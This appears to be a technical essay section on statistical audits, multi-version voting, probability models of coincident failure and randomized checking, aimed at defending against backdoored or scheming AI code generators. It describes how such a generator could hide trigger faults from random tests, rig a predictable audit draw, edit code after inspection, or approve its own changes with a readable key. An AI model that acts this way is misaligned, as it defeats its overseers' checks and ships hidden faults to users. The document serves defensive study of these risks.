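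A random audit can use a very small sample when redundancy tolerates a large share of faults in any arrangement. The Ethereum blockchain has to make sure that whoever proposes a block has published all its data. *EIP-7594* (Ryan, Feist and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding redundant data so that any half of the resulting columns is enough to rebuild everything. An attacker must therefore withhold more than half of the columns to make the data unrecoverable, and five random requests would then all succeed less than once in 32 attempts.

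A planned extension uses a 512 × 512 grid of cells. Any 256 cells in a row or column are enough to rebuild that row or column. *PANDAS* (2025) points out that the arrangement of the missing cells matters as well as their number. An attacker who withholds the cells where 257 rows cross 257 columns, about 25% of the grid, leaves each of those rows and columns with 255 cells, one too few. The paper's formula for the chance of a false pass uses this worst case. Under that formula, 11 samples are enough for 95% confidence.

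### Hiding the groups

Cloud storage poses almost the same problem as the voted triples. A client leaves a file with an untrusted company and checks random blocks of it from time to time. *Proofs of Retrievability* (Bowers, Juels and Oprea, 2013) explains that these spot checks detect only large amounts of corruption, so an error-correcting code has to repair smaller amounts.

A single Reed–Solomon code over the whole file would tolerate missing blocks in any arrangement, but it is slow for large files. *Cloud Data Auditing Using Proofs of Retrievability* (2017) notes that faster codes exist but protect only against blocks lost at random. It is also faster to divide the file into small groups and encode each one separately, but *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) shows that this fails against an attacker who can recognise the groups, for the same reason that the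 triples fail.

In one worked example, the encoded file has 140,000 blocks in 1,000 groups of 140, and each group can lose any 12 blocks. The client checks 1,137 blocks. An attacker who knew the groups could delete 13 blocks from one of them, and the check would catch this only about 10% of the time.

They fix this by hiding the groups. The client forms the groups with a secret shuffle, and encrypts and shuffles the redundant blocks, so the attacker can't tell which blocks belong together and has to delete more or less blindly. In their simulations, the attacker never had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of damaging the file and escaping detection, however many blocks it deleted. Bowers and colleagues likewise design codes so that an attacker who chooses which blocks to corrupt does no better than chance.

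*Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) proves a limit by constructing an attack that corrupts few enough bits to escape the audit but enough to make recovery impossible. To prevent this attack, every proof-of-retrievability scheme has to store more redundant data or do more work in each audit.

Hiding the groups works less well for programs than for encrypted blocks, which don't reveal the group they belong to. A generator must be told which function to write, and that identifies the other modules that will share the vote. A team can still hide from the generator which of several versions will run.

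### Drawing the versions by lot

Suppose generators write ten versions of each function, an opponent puts matching faults in three of the ten, and the team then picks three versions at random to run. Of the 120 possible selections, one contains all three faulty versions and 21 contain two, so the chance of a faulty majority is 22/120, or about 18%. If the opponent had known which three versions would run, faults in two of them would have guaranteed a faulty majority.

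The draw also helps across the whole codebase. With 30 faults to place among the 10,000 versions, the opponent does best by spoiling seven versions of each of two functions and eight of each of two others, which breaks 3.5 functions on average. When the opponent knew the triples, 30 faults broke 15 functions. But the team has to pay for more than three times as many versions, and an 18% chance of failure on one important function may still be far too high.

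Choosing versions at random stops an opponent from targeting the ones that will run, but it doesn't make any version less likely to be faulty. If one generator has put the same fault in all ten versions, all three versions in each of the 120 possible selections have that fault. Random choice is useful when something else limits how many versions the opponent controls, for example when ten unrelated vendors supply one each and no more than three are malicious.

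Choosing the versions that look best is probably better than choosing at random when faults are accidental. In *SPLASH* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter language model chose a secure program from six generated candidates 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random pick. But an opponent with access to the same model could revise a faulty version until the model selected it over the good ones. The opponent can't influence a fair random draw this way.

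### Keeping the draw fair

Both the audit and the random choice of versions work only if the code is final before the draw. A generator that can still edit the code after seeing the sample can repair the faulty modules in the sample and leave the other faults in place. Election officials also draw their audit samples after the votes are cast. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice* (2023) reports that after the November 2023 vote, Pennsylvania officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce the number their software used to select ballots for audit.

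A software team could record a cryptographic fingerprint of every module before drawing the random sample, and later check that the running system uses the same modules. Any later change weakens the result. If a generator rewrites ten modules after a clean audit, the bound rises from fewer than 30 faulty modules to fewer than 40, because all ten could be faulty. In a codebase that an agent edits every day, the bound would soon be too weak to be of much use.

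The generator must also be unable to predict the draw. If the team uses the date as the seed, or lets the coding agent write the sampling script, the generator can put every fault in the 2,715 modules that nobody will read. Inspectors may add modules that look suspicious, but those inspections shouldn't count towards the 285. Aslam and colleagues likewise assume that auditing the precincts a losing candidate chooses has no chance of finding fraud, because the candidate may choose badly.

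The inspector must then receive the selected module, not a clean substitute. This is harder to ensure when the samples come from parties that may be dishonest. Ethereum nodes request samples from other nodes, and *TCDA* (2026) observes that several designs for this kind of sampling lack a proof that they work against an arbitrary number of malicious nodes.

A real audit will often find faults. Nearly half the programs in Ron and colleagues' main experiment had faults that the acceptance tests missed, so 285 clean inspections in a row may be rare even when nobody has planted faults. If the auditor decides beforehand to accept one faulty module in the sample, ruling out 30 faulty modules takes 445 inspections instead of 284. Risk-limiting audits of elections use a more flexible rule. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* describes how officials keep examining ballots until the evidence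 for the reported outcome is strong enough, and count every ballot by hand if it never is.

### Inspectors who miss faults

We have assumed so far that the inspector recognises every fault they examine. Aslam and colleagues assume the same about recounts, where the inspector only has to compare two totals, but the assumption is much less plausible for code.

Suppose instead that the inspector recognises each faulty module with probability 0.5. The audit now detects a faulty module only if the auditor draws it and the inspector recognises it, so the module goes undetected with probability 1 − *u*/6000. Setting the thirtieth power of this probability to 0.05 gives about 570 inspections, twice as many as before. Veterinary scientists face the same problem when they test a sample of a herd for disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes an exact method by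 Cameron and Baldock, which also allows for healthy animals that test positive.

Doubling the sample doesn't work for two faults, because there aren't enough modules. Even if the inspector reads all 3,000, both faults escape a quarter of the time. A second, independent reading of every module would reduce that chance to 1 in 16, which gives about 94% confidence, just short of 95%.

| Chance of recognising a faulty module | Clean inspections to rule out 30 (95% confidence) | Clean inspections to rule out 2 (95% confidence) |
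|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284 | 2,329 |
| 0.5 | about 570 | impossible in one reading (75% at best) |
| 0.2 | about 1,425 | impossible in one reading (36% at best) |
| 0.05 | impossible in one reading (79% at best) | impossible in one reading (10% at best) |

The detection rate of 0.5 measures coverage, so it depends on the faults as much as on the inspector. An opponent who knows the inspector will choose faults it tends to miss, such as a wrong comparison in a rare boundary case that looks deliberate. Suppose the inspector recognises half the bugs from a team's own history but only one in ten of these disguised faults. If the team relies on the first rate, it will sample 570 modules and claim 95% confidence, but it would miss all 30 disguised faults about 56% of the time. If the rate is below about 0.095, even one complete reading of the codebase can't rule out 30 faults at that confidence. Repeated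 readings may not help much, since an inspector that misses a disguised fault once will probably miss it again, and so may another copy of the same model.

Nuclear inspectors have a method for part of this problem. Someone diverting nuclear material can take a lot from a few containers, which is easy to detect in any one of them, or a little from many. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency calculates its chance of detection across that range. A code auditor could do the same for different numbers of faults and kinds of disguise, but would need to know how often the inspector recognizes a fault under each kind of disguise. Physics limits how well a container can hide a missing kilogram of material, but no comparable limit is known for how well a generator can hide a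 fault. A team that tests its inspector on faults planted by its own staff learns only how well the inspector recognizes faults disguised by those staff.

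## Probability models of programs that fail together

Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so versions of a program whose authors never communicated may all get them wrong, just as a second inspector often misses the same well-disguised fault as the first. Researchers in the 1980s built a probability model on this idea. It explains why the figure of 3*p*² is usually too optimistic even when nobody has planted a fault. Researchers can also use it to calculate what an opponent gains by choosing which inputs are hard.

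### Difficulty that varies between inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. The *difficulty* of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of their programs that fail on it. Each version is a random draw from this population of programs, and the demand profile determines which inputs the versions receive.

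A single version fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty over the demand profile. Two versions drawn separately both fail on a given input *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so the probability that both fail on a random input is the average of that square:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be (E[θ])². The actual probability in the model is higher by Var(θ), which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. This excess arises even though the versions' authors work in perfect isolation in the model. If one version has failed, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail as well.

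In each row of the table below, an average version fails on one input in 1,000. The rows differ in how difficulty is spread over the inputs. The last three columns give failures per million inputs.

| Difficulty of the hard inputs | Share of inputs that are hard | Both of two versions fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of a very large number fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | all | 1 | 3 | 0 |
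| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 280 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 600 | 600 | 1,080 | 1,667 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If each version fails on 0.1% of inputs and all inputs are equally difficult, two versions fail together on one input in a million. If every version fails on the same 0.1% of inputs, they fail together on one input in a thousand, as often as one version fails alone. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes the same extreme for two identical pumps in an emergency cooling system. If every condition that stops one pump also stops the other, the second pump is useless.

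If the hard inputs have a difficulty of 0.6, voting increases the chance of failure. Most versions are wrong on those inputs, so adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting cannot increase the chance of failure, on average, if no input has a difficulty above one half.

Reliability engineers often summarise the problem with the β-factor, the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. Littlewood cites an earlier hardware study with some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. An opponent who writes all the channels can raise β to 1 by making them always fail together.

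In a case that Eckhardt and Lee thought more typical, no input has a difficulty above 0.1 and the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five versions then reduces failures by a factor of about 100. If the versions failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000, and five versions would be enough to get below one failure in a billion instead of the 17 needed here. Eckhardt and Lee invented these difficulties because they had no measurements, but later experiments have counted how often separately written programs fail together.

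Measuring θ(*x*) for even one input requires many programs written to the same specification. Collecting that many from human programmers was hardly practical, but a team can now ask a language model for a thousand programs and count how many fail on a given input. The count would reflect that model's ordinary mistakes on that request, but it would reveal little about a backdoor unless the request or the input contained the trigger.

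The formula also describes an average over all the pairs of versions a team might have drawn. Two particular versions never fail together if their failure sets do not overlap, and this can happen even if every input is equally difficult for the population they came from. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. Their model can help a team decide whether to pay for more versions, but the team still has to test the versions it gets, both individually and together.

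### Different methods for different versions

Eckhardt and Lee draw every version from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods, for example different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function. If *a*(*x*) is the difficulty under method A and *b*(*x*) the difficulty under method B, one version from each method will fail together with probability

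E[*ab*] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. Suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero elsewhere. If the hard inputs are the same for both, the versions fail together on 100 inputs per million. If only a tenth of them are the same, the rate falls to 10 per million. If a hundredth are the same, it is 1 per million, as it would be for independent failures. If none are the same, the versions never fail together.

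Negative covariance can therefore prevent at most the one failure per million that independence predicts, while positive covariance can add almost a thousand, so avoiding shared difficulty matters much more than achieving negative covariance. Changing the programming language may not be enough to avoid it, since Ron and colleagues found the circumcircle mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust.

Using two methods is still a reasonable default. The square of *a* − *b* is never negative, so *ab* is never larger than the average of *a*² and *b*². A pair with one version from each method therefore fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. If B is much less reliable than A, two versions from A may still be the better choice. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller also proved that, if the methods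 are equally good, it is best to use all of them and divide the versions among them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC.

These results apply to systems that work as long as at least one version does, such as two separate channels that can each shut down a reactor. They don't carry over to majority voting, where Littlewood and colleagues warn that mixing methods can make the system less reliable. Suppose three non-overlapping sets of inputs, R, S and T, each contain 0.05% of all inputs. Versions from method A always fail on R and S, those from B on S and T, and those from C on R and T. Each version fails on 0.1% of inputs, but a vote among one version from each method fails on 0.15%, because two of the three are wrong on every input in the three sets. Three versions from method A would have failed together on 0.1%. An opponent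 who could make each version fail on at most 0.1% of inputs would choose the mixed arrangement, because exactly two versions fail on each affected input, and two are enough to defeat the vote.

### When an opponent sets the difficulty

Suppose an opponent controls the code generator and makes every version fail on a small set of trigger inputs and nowhere else. The difficulty is then 1 on the triggers and 0 on everything else, as in the bottom row of the table but with a much smaller set. If the triggers have a total probability of one in a billion under the test profile, a million random tests all miss them with probability

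(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.001) ≈ 0.999.

In use, the system's failure rate is the share of inputs that are triggers. Whoever supplies the inputs decides that share, so the rate can be anywhere from zero, if they send no triggers, to 100%, if they send only triggers.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula is still correct for whatever difficulty function and demand profile the opponent chooses. But in their calculations they assume that the versions are a random sample and that the inputs keep arriving from the same distribution, and neither assumption holds here. They considered a population in which 60% of programs fail on the same inputs, and called it "perhaps highly unlikely". That seems fair for programmers making honest mistakes, but a backdoored generator could probably make all the programs fail on the same inputs as easily as 60% of them.

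If every input in use is a trigger, the difficulty is 1 everywhere and its variance is zero, so the versions count as failing independently. This independence is no help, because each version is certain to fail.

An opponent who writes only one of the two versions has a harder task. Say the opponent writes version A, and an honest team writes version B by a method with difficulty 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero elsewhere. If the opponent picks triggers blindly, B also fails on about one trigger in a thousand, which is the method's average difficulty. If the opponent knows which inputs are hardest for the method and puts the triggers there, B fails on one in ten, which is the method's highest difficulty. This holds even if ordinary users would almost never enter those inputs. An opponent who can run B can look for an input on which it actually fails and use that as the trigger.

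### What a million clean tests do prove

Random testing can still limit how high the failure rate of a program could be, even if an opponent wrote it. Suppose the program fails on a share *p* of inputs, weighted by the test profile. The probability that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3. So a million random tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

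According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, and about 46,000 to show that it fails on no more than one in ten thousand. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain went through this kind of test.

Like the audit bound, this bound holds however malicious the program's author is, because it depends only on the testers choosing tests at random. It also holds for a voted system tested as a whole. But if two versions have each passed a million tests, a team cannot multiply their separate bounds of three in a million to claim nine in a trillion for the pair, because both may fail on the same inputs. Without assuming independence, the team needs about three billion tests of the whole system without a failure to show a failure rate below one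 in a billion.

The testers must also know the right answers, and the program must not change after testing. Littlewood and colleagues advise treating a program as new after every fix, so that only the tests since the last change count. An "input" here must include everything the program can read. If the program can read the date, tests run in October do not cover a fault that appears only in December.

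Above all, the bound applies only to the demand profile that the testers used. If no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times as high, or about 30 in a million. But if the triggers had a total probability of one in a billion in testing, a person who sends only triggers makes them a billion times as likely, and the bound becomes useless. For some functions, a checker can avoid this problem by converting a chosen input into random ones.

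Suppose one user in a thousand is hostile and all users send the same number of inputs. The other 999 can still rely on the bound of three in a million, as long as their inputs follow the test profile and failures on the hostile user's inputs don't affect them. The bound is much less useful if a single failure could leak everyone's data.

### Whether probability applies to attackers

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probabilities can describe failures caused deliberately, such as when someone plants a trigger and later supplies it. They recall an earlier dispute over whether software reliability could be a probability, given that a program which fails on some input will fail on it every time. The failures are still uncertain to users, who do not know which inputs will arrive or which ones cause failures. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini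 argue, "deliberate" describes the mechanism of an attack and not what the defender observes. The defender doesn't know when the next new attack will succeed, and the attacker is uncertain about the system's weaknesses. A probability of this kind measures strength of belief, since there may be no series of similar events from which to calculate a frequency.

They don't claim the numbers will be accurate. They concede that attackers may exploit a hole intensively once they find it, and that extrapolating from past data is nearly impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They argue that using probabilities makes the defender's assumptions explicit, so that other people can criticise those assumptions and check that the design is consistent with them.

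Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making redundant parts fail differently. *Separation* keeps the parts away from shared causes of failure, for example by preventing the development teams from communicating. At best, it achieves independence. In *forced diversity*, designers require different algorithms or components, so that influences the parts still share affect them differently. The Littlewood–Miller model shows that this can, in theory, produce negative covariance. In *tailored diversity*, designers know where each part is weak and choose the others to be strong there.

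How much redundancy helps against an attacker depends on the attack. The internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses, are meant to provide the service as long as one of them works. Fires at different sites are nearly independent, but attacks on different servers may not be. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort required for one, but an attacker who finds a defect in software they all run needs hardly any more effort than for one. If corrupting one server can subvert the whole set, having 13 gives the attacker 13 possible targets.

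Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, which can be modeled in the same way as a pair of program versions if difficulty is the chance of missing an attack. Suppose detector A misses 10% of password attacks and 50% of attacks that use malformed messages, while detector B misses 50% and 10%. If their misses are independent within each type, both detectors miss 5% of the attacks of either type. Two different detectors that each had A's miss rates would together miss only 1% of password attacks but 25% of malformed-message attacks. Attackers facing that pair would soon switch to malformed messages, but they would gain nothing by switching against A and B.

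Independence within each type is a strong assumption. Without it, we can say only that the pair misses no more than the better detector does alone, which is 10% here for both types. Even this limit is an average over the attacks of each type, and an attacker who finds one malformed message that neither detector recognises can send it every time. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by category of attack, which helps as long as the categories are narrow enough that attackers can't find much harder-to-detect attacks within one.

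### The opposing view

According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004), the security researcher Crispin Cowan held that redundancy can deal with random faults, but that security flaws that attackers induce need different protection.

In *Merging Paradigms of Survivability and Security*, McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003) contrast a "hard intruder", who is skilled, well funded and willing to accept high risks, with a "gremlin", an imaginary creature that breaks parts at random and has no goal. Gremlins cause *stochastic faults*. Hard intruders cause *designed faults*, which they tailor to the assumptions behind a particular defence. If the defence is redundancy, the intruder repeats the attack on each copy. If the defence switches to a new configuration, the intruder adapts the attack to it. McDermott and colleagues accept a probability for how often intruders appear,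 but they think that treating designed faults as random variables would be "awkward at best and intractable in most cases".

Their objection is strongest against multiplying fixed failure rates together, which Littlewood and Strigini also reject. The two papers disagree instead about whether a defender should assign probabilities to what an intruder will do.

### Beliefs about an opponent who can respond

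Suppose a team can inspect either the circle functions or the line functions of its program, but not both, and believes with 90% confidence that an opponent has put a fault in the circle functions. Given that belief, it should always inspect the circle functions, which leaves a 10% chance of missing the fault. But an opponent who learns of this policy will put the fault in the line functions, and the team will never find it, even if the 90% estimate was reasonable before the team adopted the policy.

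If the team tosses a fair coin instead, it misses the fault half the time, wherever the opponent puts it. This is much worse than 10% if the belief was right. But the 50% depends only on the team's own coin, so it holds even if the opponent knows the policy, as long as the opponent can't see the result of the toss before placing the fault.

Accidental faults don't adapt to the system's design, so adding a third version doesn't make the inputs harder. Someone who planted a backdoor in a model before the team designed its voter can't adapt to that design either, so a belief based on known backdoors might hold up reasonably well. It would be much less reliable for a scheming model that can read the team's design documents.

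### Planning for the worst case

The security approach that McDermott and colleagues describe does not rely on beliefs about an intruder's strategy. The designer assumes that an intruder may manipulate any combination of untrusted parts in the most harmful way, and arranges the trusted parts so that the attack still fails. But a random fault can break a trusted part, so they want models that cover both random faults and attacks. They sketch one for a login protocol in which each participant may also fail at random, but consider the available mathematics not developed enough for real systems.

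Planning for the worst case also requires some limit on the opponent, because an opponent who can alter every part, including the voter, defeats any design. *Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods* (Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna, 2022) proposes redundancy for cases where a cyberattack has compromised only some of the redundant parts. A designer still has to judge how likely the attack is to stop there, and that judgement is a probability of the kind Littlewood and Strigini defend.

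A trusted vote among three vendors' versions tolerates one malicious vendor if the other two versions are right. Suppose a team thinks each vendor has a 1% chance of having a poisoned model. If the chances are independent, the probability that two or more are poisoned is about 0.03%. If half of each vendor's risk instead comes from a public dataset that all three use, there is a 0.5% chance that all three models are poisoned together, and the probability that at least two are poisoned rises to about 0.51%, or 17 times as high.

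This is Eckhardt and Lee's calculation with the state of the training data in place of the input. The team needs to estimate how likely the vendors' models are to be poisoned together, and there is little data for that estimate. It doesn't need to predict what a poisoned model will do.

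## Guarantees that rest on randomness the checker chooses

Some guarantees can be given without estimating how likely the vendors' models are to be poisoned together. They rely only on randomness that the checker draws after the program or its answer is final, so an opponent faces the same odds wherever the faults lie. The random audit and the million random tests both worked this way, but samples of practical size could not rule out two faulty modules or one rare trigger. For certain computations, a checker can bound the chance of a wrong answer on every input, including inputs the opponent supplies.

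### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the textbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that checking a claimed product takes far fewer. Suppose an untrusted program claims that *AB* = *C*. The checker fills a column *r* with *n* zeros and ones, tossing a coin for each, then computes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* and compares them. This takes three products of a matrix and a column, or about 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 1,000, that is about three million instead of a billion.

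If *C* is right, the two columns always agree. If it is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry in some row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is the sum of the entries in row *i* of *D* at the places where *r* has a one. If the checker tosses the coin for place *j* last, a one adds the nonzero entry to the sum and a zero adds nothing, so at most one of the two outcomes can make the sum zero. The check therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time.

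For example, if *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If a program returns 23 instead of 22, the error goes undetected only if the second coin gives a zero. With 20 independent columns, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing.

The limit of one half applies to every wrong *C*, so an opponent cannot improve on it by choosing the errors. But the checker must draw *r* after receiving *C*, using a random number generator that the untrusted program's author did not write and cannot predict. If *r* were known in advance to be (1, 1), the program could return 20 and 21 in place of 19 and 22, and the check would always pass because the sums are equal. The arithmetic should also be exact, because a checker that accepts rounding errors also accepts deliberate errors of the same size.

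### Checksums with and without a key

A checksum is a short number computed from a file that lets a recipient notice if the file has changed. A common 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion random garblings. It doesn't protect against an opponent who can replace both the file and the checksum, since anyone can compute the right checksum for the altered file.

A keyed checksum prevents this by using secret random numbers. One version divides the file into blocks and treats them as numbers *m*₁ to *m*ₖ below a large prime *p*. With secret numbers *r* and *s*, the checksum is

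*s* + *m*₁*r* + *m*₂*r*² + … + *m*ₖ*r*ᵏ (modulo *p*).

To get an altered file accepted with a new checksum, the opponent must make the difference between two such polynomials zero at *r*. A nonzero polynomial of degree *k* is zero at no more than *k* points, and the opponent learns nothing about *r* from the original checksum because *s* masks it. So every alteration passes with probability at most *k*/*p*. For a file of a million blocks (about 7.5 megabytes) and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this bound is about 4 in 10 trillion. The sender needs a new *s* for each file.

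A keyed checksum shows that a program hasn't changed since someone with the key approved it, but not that the program was correct. A coding agent that can read the key can also approve its own changes.

Richard Lipton showed in 1994 that if the sender and receiver share a secret, codes can reach the rate for random errors even when an opponent chooses the errors. When 5% of the bits are wrong, that rate is 0.71, compared with the 0.53 guaranteed without a secret. The sender encodes the data with a code designed for random errors, adds a secret random mask, and transmits the bits in a secret random order. The opponent chooses which transmitted bits to flip but doesn't know their positions in the codeword, so the errors fall in random positions when the receiver restores the order.

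Sender and receiver must share a long secret, because specifying a random order for 1,400 bits takes about 12,600 random bits and every block needs a new order. They can instead generate the orders from a short key, but this protects them only against opponents who lack the computing power to break the generator.

A team has to tell a code generator which function to write, but it can sometimes disguise the input it gives the finished program.

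### Correcting a program without finding its faults

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed *self-correction*, which uses a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on any input. Suppose an untrusted program *P* multiplies two numbers modulo *n*, and a user wants the product of *x* and *y*. The checker draws *r* and *s* at random from 0 to *n* − 1 and splits *x* into *r* and *x* − *r*, and *y* into *s* and *y* − *s*. Then

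*xy* = *rs* + *r*(*y* − *s*) + (*x* − *r*)*s* + (*x* − *r*)(*y* − *s*).

The checker calls *P* once for each of the four products and adds the results with trusted code. For example, 20 × 30 is 18 modulo 97. If *r* is 45 and *s* is 80, then 20 splits into 45 and 72, and 30 splits into 80 and 47. The four products are 11, 78, 37 and 86, which add up to 212, or 18 modulo 97.

Each of the four calls, taken by itself, is equally likely to be any of the *n*² possible pairs, whatever *x* and *y* are. So if *P* errs on 1% of pairs, each call errs with probability 1%, even if the opponent concentrated those errors on the inputs that matter most. The four calls depend on one another, but the chance that at least one of them errs is still at most 4%. If the checker repeats the procedure eleven times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the result can be wrong only if at least six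 trials are wrong, which has a probability of less than two in a million.

This is a vote among answers from a single program, so it needs no second version. It takes 44 calls to *P* and some trusted additions. *P* must err on fewer than one pair in eight. Otherwise, the bound on a trial's error probability reaches one half and the majority may be wrong.

A tester can bound *P*'s error rate with random tests, and the bound also holds in use because the inputs are uniformly random in both cases. After a million tests without an error, the bound is three pairs in a million. A single trial is then wrong at most 12 times in a million on any input, and a majority of three trials is wrong at most about 4 times in 10 billion. A trigger such as one particular pair of numbers becomes harmless, because *P* receives that pair only by chance.

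The tester needs to know the right answers, which usually means running a slower trusted program. For some functions, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found tests that avoid this. If *P* is supposed to multiply by 3 modulo *n*, the tester can draw random numbers *a* and *b* and check whether *P*(*a*) + *P*(*b*) equals *P*(*a* + *b*). A program that nearly always passes must agree with multiplication by some fixed number on nearly all inputs. That number might be 4 instead of 3, so the tester also checks whether *P*(*a* + 1) equals *P*(*a*) + 3.

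### An addition example that an opponent can defeat

The guarantee depends on every call being uniformly random, and a call that isn't is easy to miss. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, introduce self-correction with a program that adds and subtracts modulo *n*. To add *x* and *y*, the checker draws a random *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. They assume that the program errs on 15% of inputs, "chosen independently at random". Under that assumption, repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer works.

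This method does not work against an opponent who chooses where the faults go, because the first call always has *x* as its first argument and only the second argument is random. Suppose the program gives a sum that is one too high whenever the first argument is 7, and is right otherwise. For *n* = 1,000,000, this affects one addition in a million. But if a user wants 7 + *y*, the first call is wrong for every *u*. Every trial is then wrong, and nearly all of them give 8 + *y*, so the majority vote returns 8 + *y*.

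Splitting both numbers at random would protect the early calls but not the last one. The two arguments of the last addition must add up to the answer, so the opponent can put errors on all pairs with one particular total, which are again only 1/*n* of all pairs. The checker would have to do the last addition with trusted code, and then it could just add *x* and *y* itself. Multiplication avoids this problem because its checker combines the results with a simpler operation than multiplication.

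Unlike this introductory example, the constructions that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse do not have this weakness, because each of their queries, taken alone, has the same distribution as ordinary data.

### Programs that remember earlier calls

Self-correction assumes that a program's answer depends only on the current input, but a program that stores its earlier calls can break this assumption. In the multiplication example, it receives *r* and *s* in one call, *y* − *s* in another and *x* − *r* in a third. It can add these parts to work out *x* and *y* before the fourth call. If they match the trigger, it can answer the fourth call wrongly in every trial.

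The checker can prevent this by using four copies that can't communicate, one for each of the four products. In every trial, each copy receives a new random pair, so its stored calls contain no information about *x* or *y*. But a copy can still count its calls, so it could answer the first million correctly, pass the tests, and then answer everything wrongly.

The checker can restart a software program from the same saved image before every call. The program must also have no access to the clock, the network or any file that could hold a count. The system that enforces these restrictions must then be trusted. A chip from an untrusted factory may contain a hidden counter that the buyer cannot reset.

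### Testing amplification for untrusted chips

A *hardware Trojan* is malicious circuitry that a manufacturer hides in a chip. Its trigger can be a particular input, known as a cheat code, or a certain number of runs, known as a time bomb. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) proposed a defence against both, called *testing amplification*. It works even if one dishonest manufacturer makes every chip except a small trusted one, the *master*. The untrusted chips may exchange messages only through the master, so the method doesn't cover chips that use hidden channels such as radio.

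To guard against cheat codes, the master has the chips work in groups of three and gives each chip only random-looking *shares* of the real input. *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018) describes an implementation in which the shares of a bit *v* depend on three random bits *α*₁, *α*₂ and *α*₃ that add up to zero modulo 2. The first chip holds *α*₁ and *v* + *α*₃, the second holds *α*₂ and *v* + *α*₁, and the third holds *α*₃ and *v* + *α*₂. Each chip's two bits look like two coin tosses whether *v* is 0 or 1, but the master can recover *v* from any two chips, for example by adding *α*₁ from the first to *v* + *α*₁ from the second.

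The chips can compute on these shares. To add two shared bits, each chip adds the shares it holds. To multiply *a* and *b*, whose random bits are *α* and *β*, the first chip computes *α*₁*β*₁ + (*a* + *α*₃)(*b* + *β*₃), and the others do the same with their shares. The three results add up to *ab*, because everything else cancels. Each chip then adds another random bit to its result and sends the sum to the next chip, so that all three hold shares of the product. Any circuit can be built from additions and multiplications of bits, so this method, unlike self-correction, needs no special structure in the function, but the designer must rewrite the whole circuit as a protocol between three chips.

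To guard against time bombs, a trusted tester runs each group a random number of times between 1 and *t* before putting it to use. The tests also use random shares, so a chip's inputs don't reveal whether it is being tested. Suppose real use lasts *n* runs and a chip is set to fail on its 5,000th run. That run falls within real use only if the number of tests was one of the *n* values just below 5,000, so the chance is at most *n*/*t*. If the 5,000th run happens during testing, the tester sees the failure and rejects the chip.

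With several groups, each tested its own random number of times, the master takes a majority vote. To win it, the manufacturer needs failures in at least half of λ groups during the same *n* runs. There are fewer than 2 to the power λ ways to choose which groups fail, which leads to the bound

probability of a wrong output ≤ (4*n*/*t*)^⌈λ/2⌉,

where the exponent is half of λ, rounded up. With *t* = 1,000,000, *n* = 1,000 and five groups, this is 0.004³, or about 6 in 100 million.

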